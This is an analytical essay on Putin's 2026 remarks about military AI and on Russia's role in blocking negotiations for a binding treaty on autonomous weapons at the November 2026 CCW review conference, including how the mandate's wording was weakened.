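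Real concern would explain why Putin chose the Petrov story. A nuclear power has a selfish reason to fear a faulty algorithm on the other side, whether or not it supports treaties. He had also said in 2017 that AI brought threats that were hard to predict. He raised the military dangers again at AI Journey, a Russian bank's technology conference, where he had less to gain diplomatically than at Valdai.

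A leader can fear an arms race and still take part in it. In April 2025, Putin told his arms makers that the first to use AI in war would gain huge advantages. If he believes this, and that nobody can stop the technology, buying AI weapons in September and December 2026 is consistent with worrying about them in October.

Concern doesn't explain why Putin offered so little. Someone who fears an arms race has a reason to seek limits that also bind his rivals. Russia might reply that nobody could check such limits by looking at a drone from the outside. That is a serious objection to a treaty, but not to every smaller step. Putin could have promised, for example, that Russia would never let an algorithm order a nuclear launch. Russia would give up little by making that promise, and it follows from his own story about Petrov.

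He also made a nuclear threat, or something close to one, at the Valdai session. According to RIA Novosti, he said that if anyone attacked Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, the question of using every weapon Russia has would arise "inevitably and immediately". He added that no other country had such means of destruction, and that Russia did not intend to attack anyone. In the same session, he was asking others to worry about humanity's survival and using that worry as a means of pressure, though a leader can threaten escalation to deter an attack and still fear escalation by accident.

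The vagueness of his request is easier to explain as diplomatic posture. The Valdai audience included foreign experts, to whom a call for honest discussion would sound reasonable. Discussion would not delay any Russian drones, and rules "in the interests of all humanity" could mean almost anything. The appeal also fit his complaints about algorithms that serve other people's interests and international institutions that no longer reflect the world.

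Posturing is a weaker explanation for Putin's statement that AI already makes its own decisions in military use. A government that wanted to avoid new rules would do better to describe autonomous weapons as a distant prospect. His statement instead gave supporters of a treaty a useful quotation. The Petrov story gave them another, although it also flatters a Russian audience by presenting a Soviet officer as the man who stayed calm.

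Putin may have sincerely feared nuclear war by mistake, the subject of the Petrov story, but been indifferent to the dangers of military AI in the areas his orders to the army mostly cover: drones, battlefield command and new means of fighting. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, but it makes it harder to understand why he has made no proposal on nuclear command, where a limit would disadvantage Russia least.

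## Russia's refusal of a binding treaty at the UN weapons talks

Seven weeks after Putin called at Valdai for an international discussion about AI in weapons, Russian diplomats in Geneva refused to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most parties to the CCW had wanted to start negotiations, but on 21 November 2026 the parties instead gave their expert group two more years to "elaborate" a document, without deciding whether it would be binding. Russia resisted hardest, but the United States also opposed binding rules, so a mandate for a treaty would probably have failed even if Russia had not objected.

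### How one state can stop a decision

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995 before any army had used such weapons, had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The site's article on the November conference also gives the most detailed account of the final document.

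The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The rule applies at every stage, so a party can object to the agenda, the expert group's mandate, the group's report or a finished protocol. Supporters who expect an objection often weaken the text first, so the party doesn't have to object in public.

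The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group of Governmental Experts later took over the work. In 2023, the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair called this phrase carefully crafted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let the group set out what a treaty might contain without deciding whether there would be one. The group agreed on the elements in early September 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years.

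### Russia's arguments and the replies

Russia's delegates set out their case in the conference's preparatory committee on 7 and 8 September 2026 and said their position had not changed. The United Nations' record, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), is an automatic transcript of interpreted speech, so the exact wording is unreliable, but the arguments are clear.

Russia mainly argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It said that full compliance with existing rules would solve the problems conventional weapons cause, and that some countries and campaigners use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to push for bans.

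Supporters of a treaty agree that the law applies, but want it to be more specific. Austria asked for legal clarity and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". The law sets no specific limit, for example, on how long a drone may search for its own targets or over how large an area. The CCW's history also supports their case, since states wrote protocols on mines and incendiary weapons even though general humanitarian law already applied to them.

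Russia also sees no convincing case for "preventive" limits, according to the United Nations transcript of 8 September. Its delegate added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce harm. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that such weapons were already in use, whereas the word "preventive" implies that the danger lies in the future. Russia has probably used an autonomous weapon itself, the V2U.

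The claim about reducing harm is more serious, and the United States makes a similar one. But it applies only to weapons that work as intended. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users can't predict, and a state that valued precision would lose little by accepting it. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and an army would give up more by accepting that.

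Russia is closer to the supporters on human control than its votes suggest. Its delegate called human control important for complying with the law, but said that states should choose the forms and methods of control. Under the more specific elements that Russia accepted in September, states should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an attack, and not transfer responsibility to a machine. But the elements are not binding, and if each state chooses its own form of control, other states will have no agreed standard to hold it to.

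Opponents of a treaty can no longer easily argue that its scope is unknown. The provisional description in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The version that the group agreed in September 2026 excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the timing. It would probably exclude a Molniya drone whose pilot has locked on to a lorry, but would cover a V2U that finds the lorry itself. The description is precise enough to start drafting a legal definition, though it is not one itself. Russia's delegates did not raise the lack of a definition in either of their main September statements.

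Russia insisted that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the best place for the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. It has an obvious reason to keep the subject there, because the CCW works by consensus and Russia can block every decision. Japan has a better argument for the CCW, that rules work only if the major military powers take part. So far, though, consensus has kept those powers in the talks without committing them to anything.

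### Votes at the General Assembly

A majority in the UN General Assembly can pass a resolution on autonomous weapons over Russia's objections, but it can't force any state to give them up. Russia voted against such resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and also against ten individual paragraphs of the 2024 text. Russia's delegate said in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that both texts pursued a goal Russia could not accept.

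On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Support for a treaty was narrower than the tally suggests, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey favoured a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian, and none of them voted against the resolution.

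More than 70 states saw the expert group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. France and Germany were among the 50, though the Guardian later listed both with the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

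### An agenda that nobody could adopt

Russia has argued for years that observers at CCW meetings, such as campaign groups, abuse their right to speak by accusing governments. In 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers, so the annual meeting went ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

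In September 2026, Russia accepted the rules only for the preparatory committee, on the condition that non-governmental groups keep to their specialities and accuse no state. Its delegate asked the parties to settle the dispute before November, but they did not. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), diplomats expected on the eve of the conference that Russia would object to observers, including the European Union, speaking. Russia blocked the agenda the next day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

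The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention was working. The final document does not name the states that objected. Russia had given notice of its complaint, so the dispute alone does not prove that it was trying to stall until time ran out. But the delay took time from a conference scheduled for only five days.

### From "protocol" to "instrument"

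The parties had several proposals for the expert group's next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious one.

| Mandate | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-country proposal | A protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
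| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority backed the 2028 protocol early in the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He gives the only step-by-step account of how the closed meetings weakened that proposal.

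By Thursday evening, he reports, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states still disagree on. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.

Supporters made further concessions that night. Instead of a protocol, they offered an instrument that would mix legal obligations with voluntary measures, though still "with the presumption of a protocol". Later they gave up that presumption too. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference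 to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Documents show that states formally proposed a protocol and that the mandate they adopted does not contain the word "negotiate". The evidence for Russia's part in the closed meetings is Løvold's account and what diplomats told the Guardian. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the diplomats accused Russia of deliberately filibustering, while they said the American delegates were looking for a consensus. The two accounts support each other, but they may share sources, and diplomats who had just lost had a reason to blame Russia.

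Løvold also repeats hearsay from the corridors that the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits set at home to win concessions abroad. Even if the delegate said this and it was true, the lack of instructions by November would have been Moscow's choice, because Austria, Panama and others had demanded negotiations in front of Russian delegates ten weeks earlier.

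### What the parties adopted

Under its new mandate, the expert group is to write a document on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. The group must then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It next meets on 1 March 2027 and will again work by consensus, so Russia or any other party can block that recommendation.

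Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Her view has some basis. The old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, whereas the group must now write the instrument itself, and in two years rather than three. The parties also formally endorsed the September elements. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026, and the group will work under the same rule as in the previous three years, when it could not agree on any specific ban.

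The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity but saw the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. Sputnik's Chinese service, which belongs to the same state media group as RIA Novosti, said that 128 countries had agreed to work on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. It attributed the difficulties to disagreements between states and the need for consensus, and did not mention Russia's role.

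### The American and Israeli share

The United States had argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and it proposed a five-year mandate. Israel voted with Russia and the United States in October, and before the conference the Guardian named it among the states opposing a timetable for binding rules. Neither Løvold nor the summary of the Guardian's report mentions any role for Israel on the last night.

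Without Russia, the mandate might have kept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", since Løvold names only Russia as rejecting them at the end, but it probably still would not have been a mandate for a treaty. The commitment to a treaty was already gone from the text by 2 a.m., after concessions meant to win over both the Americans and the Russians.

### Does the refusal contradict Putin?

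Putin's reported warnings in 2026 do not mention the CCW or take a position on banning autonomous weapons. His call for discussion fits Russia's refusal to negotiate a binding treaty, because a government can discuss limits without accepting any. Three weeks earlier, his delegate in Geneva had said that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions". Putin's statement that final decisions must rest with humans is also consistent with the Russian position, since his delegate endorsed human control but left its form to each state.

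Two of Putin's other remarks are harder to reconcile with Russia's refusal. At Valdai he wanted timely rules for AI, but his diplomats reject preventive limits on weapons. He could reply that he meant AI in general. He also warned that conflicts were becoming more destructive as AI made weapons more effective, whereas his delegate expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm. If Putin is right, the claim that these weapons reduce harm, which is Russia's most attractive argument in Geneva, is much weaker.

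Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, which includes wide use of AI, is a likely motive for the refusal. The Associated Press reported that Russia, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate said in September that the CCW should balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. He did not mention the programme, so the link is an inference, though a reasonable one.

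The programme also doesn't explain why Russia blocked negotiations instead of letting others write a protocol and then declining to join. Russia may have feared that a treaty would stigmatise weapons it meant to keep, or wanted to deny the European Union and the campaigners a success. Dependence on drones doesn't determine a government's position either. Ukraine also relies on them heavily, yet the Guardian listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. However, Ukraine risked little by taking that position as long as Russia was likely to block the protocol.
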